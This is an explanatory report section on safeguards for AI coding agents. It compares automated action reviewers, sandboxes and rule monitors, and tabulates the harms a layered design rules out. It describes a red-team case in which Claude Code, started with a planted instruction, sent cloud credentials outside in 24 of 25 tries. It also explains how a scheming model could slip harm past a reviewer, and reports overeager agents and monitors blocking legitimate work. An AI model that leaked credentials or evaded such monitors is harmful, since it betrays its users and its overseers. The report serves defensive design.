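An automated reviewer can still be much better than a tired person at stopping dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers stopped 13.6% of these requests, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The project was artificial and mistakes had no consequences for the testers, so developers may be more careful with their own code.

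In an outside test of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so the uncertainty is larger. The models' own resistance probably explains most of the result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

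Results depend heavily on the cases tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account of a stress test with 128 server-administration scenarios, reports that an earlier version of Auto Mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. It missed 70% when counting only the types of action that are sent to the reviewing model. It also blocked about 20% of acceptable actions.

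OpenAI's counterpart reviews only requests to leave the Codex sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asked the user. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager and 99.3% of prompt injections.

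Trębacz and colleagues write that this does not guarantee security and should not be relied on against a scheming model. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer cannot see it.

Adding a reviewer also weakens the sandbox's guarantee that no command writes outside the project folder. A command can now do so if a model approves it, which puts the model in the trusted computing base. Cowork's original design avoided this because no component could authorize an exception. A company can do the same with Codex by turning off approval requests and keeping the sandbox on, so the agent has to work within the sandbox's limits.

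A reviewer that judges what the user wants also offers little protection when someone has tricked the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from the user, so it matched the user's apparent wishes. A sandbox that kept Claude from reading the credentials or reaching the address would have prevented the leak.

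### The cost in blocked work

Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE usually decides in under a millisecond. Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane slowed an agent's recorded work by 1.9%, and the heaviest test by less than 8.4%. This overhead is modest, and the bigger problem is that the rules block some legitimate work.

On AgentDojo, even FORGE's better rules reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. But on a customer-service benchmark, adding FORGE increased success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. Those tasks require the agent to follow the airline's policy, so stopping a violation often led the agent to correct its approach. Hong and colleagues' symbolic checks for narrow agents had a similar effect. Rules seem to reduce task completion least when they state requirements that the task already has.

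Coding rules are harder to state precisely. In Zheng and colleagues' coding test, ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 recorded runs that followed the rules, and 17 of those errors came from rules that were too broad. It intervened in 16% of the workplace tasks that had been safe without it.

The wording of a monitor's refusal also affects how the agent responds. When ActPlane's message included the broken rule and how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 97.7% of the violations that ActPlane detected, compared with 31.4% when the same checks returned only a generic error. Explanations also made agents more likely to change course after a wrong refusal.

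People may respond to frequent refusals by removing the protection, so a strict policy could end up protecting less than a looser one that developers leave on. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. About 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI.

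Isolation can reduce this pressure. After Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because commands inside it no longer needed approval. But isolation created a different problem for some companies, whose security software couldn't monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine.

### What the password-reset project gains

Suppose the company combines the mechanisms as follows:

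- The agent works in a sandbox with a dummy mail key, a test database and no production credentials. No reviewer can make exceptions.
- A network filter allows only downloads of approved packages and pushes to the company's repository.
- The repository refuses direct pushes to the main branch, and the agent's account can't change its settings.
- The build server scans each branch without access to production. A person approves each merge.
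- The company keeps the policy and the backups where the agent can't change them.

In the table, "ruled out" assumes that the components behave as described and that the agent can't gain extra access through anything it can reach. "Untouched" means that none of these mechanisms checks for the harm, although the person approving the merge might notice it.

| Harm | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the production database while it works | Ruled out | It has no credentials for the database and no route to it |
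| The agent leaks the real mail key | Ruled out | The key is never on its machine |
| The agent pushes directly to the main branch | Ruled out | The repository refuses such pushes, whatever command it uses |
| The agent changes its own policy | Ruled out | The policy is outside its reach |
| Source code leaks through a permitted host | Less likely | The filter blocks other hosts and uploads to the registry, but the choice of downloads can still carry information |
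| The agent installs a harmful package | Less likely | Approval and scanning catch known problems |
| The reset page has an injection flaw | Less likely | The scanner recognizes common forms of the flaw |
| The agent overwrites a developer's unfinished work | Less likely to be permanent | Backups restore what the developer had before the last copy |
| A reset token works twice | Untouched | The faulty edit has the same system effects as a correct one, and the scanners have no rule about reset tokens |
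| A stranger can change the old mobile app's sign-in keys | Untouched | Nobody listed the keys as something to protect |
| The agent never finishes the feature | Untouched | Blocking actions can't make it succeed |
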